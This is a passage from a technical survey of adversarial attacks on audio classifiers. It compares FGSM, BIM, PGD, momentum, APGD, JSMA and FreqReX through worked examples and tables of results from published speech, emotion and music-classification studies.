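| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.325 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.15 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −1.4 |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM. After that step, a is above 1/6, so the gradient for b changes sign and the second step moves b the other way. The label flips at step three. From step five on, each update pushes a above 1 and clipping returns it to 1. At step six, both samples are at their limits and the margin is at its minimum, so further steps change nothing.

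*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) distinguishes BIM-a, which stops at the first misclassification, from BIM-b, which runs for a set number of steps. In the example, BIM-a would stop at step three and BIM-b could continue to step six. Both give the same error count, but they differ in how loud the perturbation is and how confident the classifier is in its wrong answer.

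### Projected gradient descent and random starts

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated BIM as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation. After each step, PGD replaces the perturbation with the nearest allowed one, which is called projection. For an L∞ budget, this is the same clipping as in BIM. For an L2 budget, PGD scales the whole perturbation down to fit if it exceeds the budget. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss, as the attacker does, is equivalent to descending on its negative.

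Mądry and colleagues also start the attack at a random point within the budget. A restart runs the attack again from another random point, and the attacker keeps the run with the highest loss. This guards against local optima, which no small move can improve even though better points exist elsewhere.

The example has such a trap at (−1, 1). The margin there is 0.2, so the classifier is still correct, but following the slopes would lower a and raise b further, which the clipping prevents. With very small steps, the attack gets stuck there from any starting point where a is less than b − 2/3. Those points make up 2/9 of the allowed square, so about 22% of random starts fail. Three independent starts would all fail only about 1% of the time. BIM avoids this trap because it starts at (0, 0), outside that region, but on another clip the clean starting point could lie inside such a region.

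In real networks, the local optima seem to be more similar in loss than in this example. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Small differences in loss can still change the predicted label. On a digit classifier they had trained to resist attacks, one 40-step run reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and 20 such runs reduced it to 90.4%.

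Random starts also help when the gradient at the clean recording is uninformative. Nakamura, Takahashi and Nakashika (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Speaker Embedding Models for Voice Privacy Protection*, tried to disguise speakers by minimizing the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered recordings. At the clean recording the two embeddings are identical, so the cosine is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero in exact arithmetic. The computed signs come only from rounding error, so FGSM would be useless with this loss. An iterated attack can still work, because any small first step moves it to a point where the gradient is informative.

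Papers use the names FGSM, BIM and PGD inconsistently. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi et al., 2021) defines BIM, which it calls iterative FGSM, as L∞ PGD without the random start, and FGSM as a single step of BIM. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba et al., 2021) calls BIM equivalent to L∞ PGD and treats random starts as optional. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) includes clipping in PGD but not in iterative FGSM. Readers therefore have to check each paper for the starting point, the clipping and the number of restarts.

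Some of the printed formulas are wrong if taken literally. Mądry and colleagues' formula for PGD evaluates the gradient at the clean input x, as does the one in Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*. Every step would then repeat FGSM's direction, and iterating would be pointless. The gradient should be evaluated at the current point xᵗ, as in Kamel and colleagues' version for audio. Nakamura and colleagues' formula clips the altered waveform when it should clip the perturbation. Implemented as written, it would flatten nearly the whole recording to ±0.001.

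### Momentum

A large fixed step size can overshoot the minimum, and a small one is slow to reach it. If α = 1 in the example, the attack goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both slopes have the opposite sign there, so the next step returns to (0, 0). The attack alternates between these points forever, and the margin is 0.6 at both. If α = 0.01, it reaches the minimum but takes 134 steps.

Momentum is one way to steady the search. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total v of past gradients and step in the direction of its sign:

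v ← μv + g/‖g‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(v).

The decay factor μ controls how long past gradients affect the update, and setting μ = 0 recovers BIM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm prevents a single unusually large gradient from dominating the accumulated gradient. If the gradient at a waveform sample keeps changing sign, its contributions partly cancel. If the sign stays the same, they add up and can carry the attack past a small dip in the loss.

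In their experiments, momentum mainly helped transfer attacks. BIM already fooled an undefended image classifier in every case, so momentum could not improve on it. When they used the same images against a second network, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. They suggest that plain iteration fits the perturbation too closely to one model's loss.

### APGD

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) present APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The user chooses only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move from one end of the allowed perturbation range to the other, and halves it when progress stalls.

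It decides whether to halve at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the long first period explores widely and the later ones refine. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

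The first condition detects steps that keep overshooting. The second detects cycles, in which at least half the steps may raise the loss without improving on the best loss found so far. After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best point it has found. At the end of the run, it outputs the best point, even if later steps were worse.

APGD adds momentum to each update. It first computes z, the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach. It then moves 0.75 of the way to z, adds 0.25 of its previous move, and projects the result back into the budget.

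When the attack starts at (0, 0) in the two-sample example, these rules give margins of 0.6, 0.975, 0.319, −0.9 and −1.4 over the first five steps. The large first step lands on (1, 1), as FGSM's does, and the second raises the margin, but the attack reaches the minimum at step five without halving its step size. Without momentum, steps of 2ε would alternate between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) until the first checkpoint.

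Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three fixed step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 image classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where gradients mislead attacks, and on those the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed setting. This gain is small, but in practice APGD avoids the search for that setting.

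### What accumulates over the steps

In k steps of size α, a sample moves a total distance of at most kα, but it is never more than ε from its original value. In the example, sample b goes up by 0.25 and then down by 1.25, so it moves a total of 1.5 but ends 1 away from its starting point.

An attack that takes k steps of size α from the clean recording can reach the edge of the budget only if kα is at least ε. From a random start, kα may need to be as large as 2ε, because a sample that starts at −ε could have to end at +ε. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which they chose to reach the edge without too much computation. Villalba and colleagues used 1.25ε/α steps for their version of BIM on speech.

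An attack can reach the edge before it has converged. In the example, kα equals ε after four steps, and a is then at its limit, but b is only at −0.5 because its first step went the wrong way. Villalba and colleagues' rule would give five steps, one fewer than b needs. The shortfall can be much larger in practice. For an image classifier trained to resist attacks, at ε = 8 and α = 2, Mądry and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Seven steps allow a path of 14, or 1.75ε, but they left accuracy 4.2 points higher than 20 steps did.

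Nakamura and colleagues' speaker experiment has the same pattern. They held ε at 0.001 and α at a tenth of that, and measured how often each speaker-recognition network still identified the speaker in 100 altered recordings:

| Steps | Path length allowed | X-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | MelStyleEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 2ε | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 4ε | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
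| 60 | 6ε | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 8ε | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 10ε | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Accuracy on ECAPA-TDNN had levelled off by 40 steps, while accuracy on MelStyleEncoder fell by nearly two thirds between 20 and 100 steps. The same ε and path length can therefore be enough for one network and far too little for another. The X-vector figures go up as well as down, probably because the attack maximises the change in the embedding, which doesn't always make the network identify the wrong speaker. With 100 recordings, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to one recording.

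Some experimenters set α = ε/k, so that the k steps add up to the budget ε. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) does this to give PGD the same power as FGSM, and *REVERB-FL* (2025), a study of audio classifiers trained across many devices, uses the same rule. Clipping already makes the budgets equal, so the rule only weakens PGD. If the attack starts from the clean audio, a sample that moves the wrong way once ends 2α short of the edge of the allowed range.

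The handicap makes one comparison informative, because any advantage PGD still has can't come from a longer path. Liu, Wu and colleagues attacked detectors of fake speech and measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. For one detector, at ε = 1 on its log-spectrogram input, the rate was 24.9% under FGSM and 62.7% under PGD. PGD also had five random restarts, which may explain part of the gap, but most of it more likely comes from recomputing the gradient.

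The extra steps of an iterated attack mostly give it a better set of signs. A perturbation with every sample at +ε or −ε is a corner of the L∞ budget, and the budget for a one-second clip of 16,000 samples has 2^16,000 corners. FGSM picks one of them from a single gradient. In the example, it picks (1, 1), while BIM ends at (1, −1). Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea in adversarial training by moving every perturbation that PGD found onto a corner. Their image classifiers reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so PGD's ability to reach points inside the budget made no real difference.

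### Equal ε, unequal SNR

FGSM moves every sample by the full ε, except samples that have zero gradient because they don't affect the classifier's output, such as those at the end of a clip that the classifier truncates, and samples so close to full scale that the valid range limits the change. Without these exceptions, the perturbation of a clip with d samples has an L2 norm of ε√d, the largest that the L∞ budget allows, so no other attack with the same ε can have a lower SNR.

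PGD's perturbation can be quieter than FGSM's under the same budget. A sample whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and may end anywhere within the budget, and an attack that stops at the first misclassification leaves many samples short of the edge. In the example, the label has flipped by step three, when the perturbation has an L2 size of 0.79. FGSM's failed attempt has a size of 1.41, which is 5 dB louder. If half the samples in a long clip end at the edge and the rest end evenly spread between −ε and ε, PGD's perturbation is 1.8 dB quieter than FGSM's.

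A random start has the same effect on a one-step attack. In the usual version, which *SORA* (2026) describes, the attacker adds uniform noise within the budget, takes one FGSM step of 1.25ε, and then clips the result. By Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula, the perturbation has a typical L2 size of about 0.89ε√d, which makes it about 1 dB quieter than one from plain FGSM.

The gap often closes as the number of steps grows. Jati and colleagues attacked a speaker classifier with FGSM and with 100 steps of PGD, both at ε = 0.002, and report an SNR of about 30 dB for each. Their PGD step size was α = ε/5, so 100 steps could move each audio sample a total of 20ε, more than enough for most samples to reach the limit of ±ε. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, with ε fixed, PESQ scores and the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (a relative of the scale-invariant SNR) both fell as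 the number of steps rose from 10 to 100.

Attacks compared at equal ε are not necessarily equally loud. Nafez and colleagues run every attack within a 27 dB L∞ limit and describe this as a comparison at equal perturbation energy, but the limit only caps the energy. FGSM would reach 27 dB, while PGD could be quieter. If PGD is quieter and still does more damage, the comparison understates its advantage. To make the energies equal, an experimenter can scale each final perturbation up to an L2 limit, as Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues do.

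### Extra steps and extra budget

The example also shows that more steps can help an attack when a larger ε does not. FGSM fails at every ε, and increasing ε makes it weaker. With 1.5 times the original budget, it reaches (1.5, 1.5), where the margin is 1.5, compared with 0.6 for the clean input. BIM flips the label at step seven with half the original budget, using limits of ±0.5 and steps of 0.125. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore level off or even rise as ε grows, while the model's true robust accuracy keeps falling.

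Experimenters can also increase the budget by accident if they leave out the clipping and keep α fixed, because every extra step then lets the perturbation grow. Six unclipped steps of 0.25 take the example to (1.5, −1), with a margin of −2.5, and part of that drop comes from exceeding the limit on a. Dong and colleagues note that either clipping or setting α = ε/k prevents this. But setting α = ε/k also shrinks the steps as k rises, so a comparison between 10 and 100 steps changes both the number of steps and their size.

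Croce and Hein call APGD "budget-aware", where "budget" means the number of steps, and ε stays fixed. They also warn against judging an attack's strength by its step count, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few steps at a lower loss than a better choice of step size would reach. In the example with α = 1, the margin would still be 0.6 after a million steps.

Computation is a fairer measure of an attack's effort than step count, because doubling the number of random starts adds as much computation as doubling the number of steps. FGSM needs one gradient per clip. Joshi and colleagues' strongest PGD setting uses 100 steps with 10 random starts, so it needs about 1,000 gradients per clip, and its perturbations must stay within the same ε.

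## Attacks that accumulate change on chosen features

BIM and PGD can change every input value at every step, and their later steps refine the same perturbation. Other iterated attacks build a perturbation one feature at a time. A feature is any number the attacker can change, such as a waveform sample, a frequency or a cell of a spectrogram. The attacker changes the most promising feature, checks the classifier's label, and changes another if the label is still correct. The attacker tries to keep the number of changed features (the L0 size) small, but often puts little or no limit on how much each one changes.

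### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot and colleagues introduced the best-known attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attacker first picks a wrong label t to aim for, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian, a table of derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ that gives the effect of each feature xᵢ on each class score Fⱼ.
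2. Compute each feature's saliency. Let aᵢ be the feature's effect on the score of t, and bᵢ its total effect on the scores of all other classes. The saliency is aᵢ·|bᵢ| if aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise.
3. Raise the feature with the highest saliency by a fixed amount θ, and remove it from the search.
4. Stop if the classifier now outputs t, or if the attack has changed a set fraction γ of the features. Otherwise, return to step 1.

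The attack can also lower features, using the same rule with the signs of aᵢ and bᵢ reversed. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes both versions.

Suppose an input has three features. Raising the first adds 0.9 to the target's score but also adds 0.2 to its competitors' scores, so the feature's saliency is zero. Raising the second adds 0.3 to the target's score and subtracts 0.4 from its competitors' scores, for a saliency of 0.12. Raising the third adds 0.5 and subtracts 0.1, for a saliency of 0.05. JSMA raises the second feature, even though it has the smallest effect on the target's score.

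This only works if the class scores can change independently. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the original attack used the scores before the softmax, and Carlini and Wagner later tried the probabilities after it. Probabilities sum to one, so bᵢ = −aᵢ and the saliency becomes aᵢ², so the attack picks the feature that raises the target's probability fastest.

In the original image tests, JSMA succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the features on average. JSMA is very slow, according to the survey. Computing a Jacobian takes about one backward pass per class, and JSMA may need a new Jacobian for every feature it changes, while each BIM step takes only one backward pass.

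The two-sample example from the previous section shows why recomputing the slopes is worthwhile. Its margin was 0.6 − a − 0.2b + 1.2ab, and FGSM failed because it moved both samples to (1, 1), where the margin is still 0.6. An attack that changes one sample at a time starts with a, which has the steeper slope, and flips the label at (1, 0), where the margin is −0.4. If the attack continues and recomputes the slopes, it finds that lowering b now reduces the margin, and it reaches the minimum of −1.4 at (1, −1). If it relied on the original slopes, it would raise b and return the margin to 0.6. Even with recomputing, a one-at-a-time search can miss two features that lower the margin only when they change together.

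### JSMA, FGSM and BIM on speech emotion

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, compared the three attacks on acted speech in German, Italian and English. They trained one network per language to recognise five emotions from three-second clips. Each network took as input a log-mel spectrogram of 128 bands by 261 time frames (33,408 cells). They standardised the spectrograms so that a change of 1 in a cell is about one standard deviation. The attacks changed these cells, not the waveform.

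| Accuracy (%) | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| FGSM, best ε for each language | 10.9 (ε = 1.25) | 7.0 (ε = 0.5) | 14.6 (ε = 0.25) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 17.1 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| BIM, ε = 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| JSMA, θ = 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

BIM took up to 100 steps of size 0.1, and JSMA could change any number of cells (γ = 1). The researchers' main comparison uses each attack's most damaging setting. On German, FGSM's ε was therefore five times BIM's, but FGSM still did less damage. At equal ε, BIM did much more damage than FGSM on German and English, and almost the same amount on Italian.

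JSMA appears strongest, but its budget isn't comparable with BIM's. Each JSMA step raised a cell by 1, while BIM could change a cell by at most 0.25, so neither attack could have produced the other's perturbations. JSMA also changed very few cells. Its average change across all 33,408 cells was 0.002 to 0.003, compared with about 0.15 for BIM, which means it changed roughly 70 to 100 cells if it changed none of them twice.

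BIM's remaining accuracy is also odd because it was identical at five values of ε from 0.25 to 1.25, although the loss kept rising. A possible explanation is that the attack library pushes each clip away from the label the model predicts, unless the experimenter supplies the true labels. The attack can then correct a clip that the classifier originally got wrong. The classifiers misclassified 9% to 13% of the clean clips, which is enough to account for the 6% to 8% accuracy left under BIM. If so, BIM may have fooled the classifiers on every clip they originally got right, and JSMA's lower figures don't make it a stronger attack. The same effect could explain why FGSM seems to beat BIM on Italian, by about six clips out of 987.

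The study shows that changing a few cells can change the classifier's label. Even a gradient-free search limited to changing ten cells cut accuracy to 54.7% on German, 36.4% on Italian and 32.2% on English. However, Facchinetti and colleagues report that a listener can usually recognise the attacked audio by a clear drop in volume.

### FreqReX and single-frequency changes

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, choose features with a causal test instead of a gradient. Their tool, FreqReX, applies one Fourier transform to a whole clip. A 30-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has about 240,000 frequencies, spaced 1/30 Hz apart. Each is a steady tone that lasts for the whole clip, so changing one has an L0 size of 1 in the frequency representation but changes nearly all 480,000 samples of the waveform.

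FreqReX searches for sufficient subsets of frequencies using only the model's inputs and outputs. A subset is sufficient if the model gives the original label to the sound rebuilt from those frequencies alone, and no smaller part of the subset would do the same. The responsibility of a frequency is 1/|S|, where S is the smallest sufficient subset that contains it. If that subset has four frequencies, the responsibility is 0.25. A frequency that belongs to no sufficient subset has a responsibility of zero.

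There are too many subsets of frequencies to test them all, so FreqReX approximates the ranking. It divides the frequencies into parts, queries the model with different combinations of parts, and subdivides the parts that matter. It repeats this with new divisions until the ranking settles. It then rebuilds the clip by adding frequencies, most responsible first, until the original label has held for five additions in a row with at least half the original confidence. It requires five in a row because adding another frequency can change the label again.

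The share of a clip's frequencies that a model needs varies a lot by genre. On average, five music classifiers needed between 0.1% and 2.2% of the frequencies to recognise classical music, and between 10.5% and 40.4% to recognise rock.

The attack works through this ranking:

1. Change the amplitude of the most responsible frequency by the largest permitted amount.
2. If the label stays the same, change the next frequency as well, and continue up to a limit of 1,000.
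3. Once the label changes, keep the same frequencies and look for the smallest change in amplitude that still works.

Unlike JSMA, it doesn't recompute the ranking after each change.

Kelly and Chockler tested five classifiers on 1,000 music clips in ten genres, and three on 1,014 clips of singing in eight emotions. They report that changing one frequency changed the label for 58% of inputs, and changing five did so for 78%. Their own results table doesn't support either figure as a general rate:

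| Classifier | Label changed within 1,000 frequencies (% of clips) | One was enough (% of those) | Five were enough (% of those) | One was enough (% of all clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: DistilHuBERT, version 1 | 79 | 58 | 72 | 46 |
| Genre: DistilHuBERT, version 2 | 78 | 48 | 57 | 37 |
| Genre: Wav2Vec2 | 55 | 40 | 69 | 22 |
| Genre: Whisper | 82 | 25 | 45 | 21 |
| Genre: AST | 48 | 18 | 32 | 9 |
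| Emotion: Wav2Vec2 | 99 | 79 | 91 | 78 |
| Emotion: DistilHuBERT | 75 | 35 | 55 | 26 |
| Emotion: Whisper | 99 | 9 | 20 | 9 |

Only one classifier has the 58% rate, and none has 78% for five frequencies. The middle columns also seem to count only successful attacks. The paper describes the Wav2Vec2 emotion classifier's 79% that way, and if the columns counted all attacks, the Wav2Vec2 genre classifier would have a higher success rate with five frequencies (69%) than with 1,000 (55%). The last column multiplies the two rates to give a share of all correctly classified clips. Averaged over the eight models, one frequency was enough for about 31% of clips and five for about 43%. These rates are still striking for 1 to 5 frequencies out of 240,000, but they are well below the headline figures.

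A second version of the attack also limits how much of the clip is changed over time. It takes the amplitude change that worked, finds the nearest band in a spectrogram with short windows, and applies the change one window at a time until the label flips. According to the results table, this worked on nearly every clip on which the first version had succeeded, although the paper's introduction gives a rate of 62%. Nearly all of the successes used windows of 256 samples, or 16 milliseconds at this sample rate. With windows this short, each band is 62.5 hertz wide and covers about 1,875 of the original frequencies, so a "single frequency" in this version is much broader than in the first.

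Kelly and Chockler say that these changes "frequently do not survive" being saved as integers in a WAV file, but give no rate. If a recording's samples are already whole numbers of 16-bit units (about 0.00003 each), adding a tone that peaks below half a unit and then rounding restores the original recording exactly. On a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.063, such a tone has an SNR above 75 dB, far quieter than the perturbations in most audio attacks. The attack tends to produce changes this small because its last stage looks for the smallest change that works. A slightly louder tone might survive rounding, but Kelly and Chockler don't test this. The changes survive if the attacker saves the values as a floating-point array and passes it directly to the model, which some programming interfaces allow. The reported rates therefore apply to that attacker, not to one who uploads a WAV file.

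### Fragile labels and redundant information

Work on the inside of audio networks suggests that they store the relevant information in more than a few places, even if one frequency can change a label. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, studied the speech networks HuBERT and Whisper with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their set had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at any moment. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to see which features carried which information.

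The best 10 to 150 features captured most of what a probe needed to tell male from female speakers or clean speech from noisy speech. Accents and emotions, with five classes each, took 500 to 3,000. But removing the information completely required suppressing about 2,000 features. The gap between recognising and erasing was wider still for spoken vowels. One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, but erasing the letter "A" took 1,152.

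The number of features needed to erase a vowel depends on the probe. With regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, it was only 160 to 400. Aparin and colleagues prefer the higher count from the unpenalised probe because the penalty may stop a probe from finding information that is still there. But they acknowledge that the unpenalised probe was unstable, since it had more features than training examples. With either probe, erasing a vowel takes at least 80 times as many features as recognising it.

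An attacker can sometimes flip a classifier's label by changing one feature, even when many other features carry the same information. Suppose a network has 100 internal features that all equal +1 for a calm voice and −1 for a sad one, and the classifier adds them up, answering "calm" if the total is positive and "sad" if it is negative. Any one feature is enough to identify the emotion, so setting 99 of them to zero for a calm voice leaves a total of +1 and the label stays "calm". But if an attacker moves just one feature from +1 to −100, the total becomes −1 and the label changes to "sad". A new probe trained on the other 99 features would still identify the voice as calm. If the attacker could only move features between −1 and +1, changing the label to "sad" would take 51 of them.

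Deleting a feature only sets it to zero, while an attacker can push it far beyond its normal range. AudioSAE did this in a different task, adding a fixed push to 100 of the 6,144 features to stop Whisper from detecting speech in recordings that contain none. A mild push raised the word error rate on real speech from 5.2% to 5.5%, and one three times as strong raised it to 98.4%.

An attacked classifier also keeps the weights it learned, and may rely heavily on one copy of the information while other copies go unused. Aparin and colleagues retrained their vowel probe after every deletion, so it could switch to the remaining copies. Finally, one input feature can shift many internal features together. For example, a tone that lasts for a whole clip reaches every moment the network analyses. AudioSAE didn't attack these networks, so it can't confirm that any of this explains the FreqReX results,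 but the two findings are compatible.

### Limiting an attack to part of the input

Suppose two attackers have the same limit on perturbation size, but one may change only certain features. The unrestricted attacker can use every perturbation the restricted one can, so true robust accuracy can't be lower under the restricted attack. This holds for any choice of features, including frequency bands and time segments.

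Measured accuracy doesn't always follow this rule. In the two-sample example, an attacker who may change only sample *a* succeeds, while FGSM, which may change both samples, fails. If a restricted attack beats an unrestricted one at the same size limit, the unrestricted attack has missed at least one successful change that it was allowed to make.

The linear approximation gives a rough estimate of how much an attack weakens when it can change only some features. If the gradient has the same magnitude everywhere and the attacker may change only m of d features, an L∞ attack needs a limit d/m times larger to raise the loss as much as an unrestricted attack, which is 40 times larger for 2.5% of the features. An L2 attack needs a limit only √(d/m) times larger, or about 6 times, because the attacker can put all of the perturbation's energy into those m features. Both factors shrink if the attacker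 picks the features with the largest gradients.

Srivastava (2024), in *Vulnerability of Neural Network based Speaker Recognition systems*, tested such restrictions on a network that identifies 927 speakers from mel spectrograms. The attack was an iterated FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong speaker, with a mask that blocked changes outside the permitted cells. One mask allowed only the cells with the largest gradients at the start:

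| Cells the attack could change | Success rate | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61 |
| Top 2.5% | 89.2% | 1,048 |
| Top 1.25% | 63.9% | 1,401 |

Srivastava stopped each run at 5,000 steps but set no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack on 2.5% of the cells took 17 times as many steps, so each permitted cell could move 17 times as far. Changing a small part of the spectrogram is often enough for the attack to succeed if the changes can be large, but these results don't show how robust the network would be to a restricted attack at a fixed ε.

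Attacks limited to about a third of a second succeeded more than 75% of the time, regardless of the segment's position in the clip. When Srivastava narrowed the segment to 23 milliseconds, listeners noticed more distortion. On a scale from 0 (none) to 2 (significant), their average ratings ranged from 0.84 to 1.38 depending on the position, compared with 0.44 to 0.90 for the longer segment. A shorter segment probably requires larger changes to the cells that remain.

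Srivastava also limited the attack to frequency ranges 1 kHz wide, and success mostly fell as the range moved higher. This may be because the attacker had more spectrogram cells to change in the lower ranges. Mel bands widen with frequency, so of the spectrogram's 80 mel bands up to 8 kHz, about 27 lie below 1 kHz and only about 4 lie between 7 and 8 kHz. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies more on low frequencies.

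An attack can also target the network's internal features. The attacker picks another recording r and looks for a small δ that minimises ‖h(x + δ) − h(r)‖₂, where h gives the activations at some layer. Matching a whole set of activations is a stricter goal than causing a wrong label, which might require changing only a few of them. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, found that such attacks needed less distortion when they targeted deeper features, but always more than an ordinary attack on the final output.

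Comparing a restricted attack with an unrestricted one reveals little about the effect of the restriction if the two also have different size limits. For example, JSMA takes steps of 1 while BIM has a limit of 0.25, and Kelly and Chockler give neither an ε nor an SNR for FreqReX's amplitude changes. Counting the changed features doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on the representation. A click changes one sample but spreads across every frequency, while a steady tone does the reverse. To compare such attacks, an experimenter can convert both perturbations to waveforms and hold them to the same SNR. Neither attack is then guaranteed to be stronger unless one can produce every perturbation available to the other.

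## One step against many on undefended classifiers

An undefended classifier has had ordinary training and no protection against attacks. In most published comparisons on such classifiers, iterated attacks reduce accuracy more than FGSM does at the same ε. The gap ranges from nothing to nearly all of the model's accuracy, and in several studies it is partly due to how the researchers set up the attacks.

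### Time series and musical instruments

The broadest comparison comes from time series. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, 2019) attacked a residual network on 85 public datasets, including heart traces, engine noise and electricity use. At ε = 0.1, FGSM cut accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89% (apparently percentage points). If a series has a standard deviation of 1, FGSM at this ε gives an SNR of 20 dB. The researchers used their software's default step size and number of steps for BIM and didn't list the values.

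These averages probably understate how many predictions BIM changed. The attacks didn't use the true labels, so they could correct a prediction the network originally got wrong, as may have happened in the speech-emotion study. With two classes, changing every prediction turns an accuracy of 80% into 20%. On a two-class dataset of Spanish and French ham, BIM lowered accuracy from 80% to 21%. It may have changed nearly every prediction there, although the accuracy suggests that the attack failed on a fifth of the series.

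Short series were harder to attack. On an electricity demand dataset with only 24 values per series, both attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3. This fits the linear approximation, in which FGSM's effect grows with the length of the input.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also varied ε on recordings of engine noise. BIM brought accuracy close to zero as ε grew, but FGSM stopped fooling the network at larger values. A full step can overshoot, as it did in the two-sample example.

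Prinz and Flexer compared the attacks differently on their instrument classifier. For each attack, they searched a grid of settings and kept the setting with the highest average SNR among those that fooled the classifier on at least 150 of 200 clips. They then repeated the selection with a minimum of 180 clips.

| | Clips fooled | Accuracy | Average SNR | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.835 | – | – |
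| FGSM, at least 150 | 153 | 0.250 | −7.74 dB | 1 |
| PGD, at least 150 | 152 | 0.171 | 40.13 dB | 16 |
| FGSM, best available | 179 | 0.130 | −24.83 dB | 1 |
| PGD, at least 180 | 191 | 0.026 | 16.47 dB | 2 |

At the 150-clip level, FGSM's SNR was 47.87 dB lower than PGD's, so its perturbation had about 250 times the amplitude (10^(47.87/20)). FGSM's perturbation had about 2.4 times the amplitude of the recording, while PGD's had about a hundredth.

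At that volume, FGSM may have worked mostly by drowning out the instrument. Prinz and Flexer tested random noise only at about 42 dB, so they have no comparison at −7.74 dB. They found that with large perturbations the classifier increasingly answered "gong", "harmonica" or "hi-hat", whatever the instrument. A hi-hat sounds a lot like a burst of noise, so loud noise of any kind might cause roughly the same answers.

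Iteration alone also can't explain the 250-fold difference. PGD stopped as soon as a clip's label changed, while FGSM moved every sample of every clip by the same amount. Unlike FGSM, the iterated attacks used the Adam optimiser, which adds a form of momentum by keeping running averages of past gradients.

The grid of attack settings also affects the measured SNR. When the minimum rose from 150 clips to 180, PGD's SNR fell by 24 dB. A targeted iterated attack in the same study met both minimums, and its SNR fell only from 44.23 to 42.98 dB. Since much quieter perturbations could fool just as many clips, PGD's large fall probably reflects the settings available in its grid.

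### Speaker identification

Comparisons at equal ε are easier to interpret. *FoolHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) attacked a network that identifies 250 speakers, using 2,500 four-second recordings. With ε = 0.004 for both attacks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 36.9% under FGSM and to 0.4% under ten steps of BIM. BIM's recordings had slightly better speech quality, with an average PESQ score of 3.36 compared with 3.21 for FGSM, so BIM's advantage didn't come from a louder perturbation.

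Joshi and colleagues tested several networks on a task with 40 speakers and 1,283 recordings, at values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.2. BIM's step size was always ε/5. These are the results for two of the networks, in percent:

| ε | ResNet34, FGSM | ResNet34, BIM | Transformer, FGSM | Transformer, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.0001 | 99.1 | 92.2 | 96.3 | 81.9 |
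| 0.001 | 95.8 | 14.8 | 80.6 | 20.3 |
| 0.01 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |

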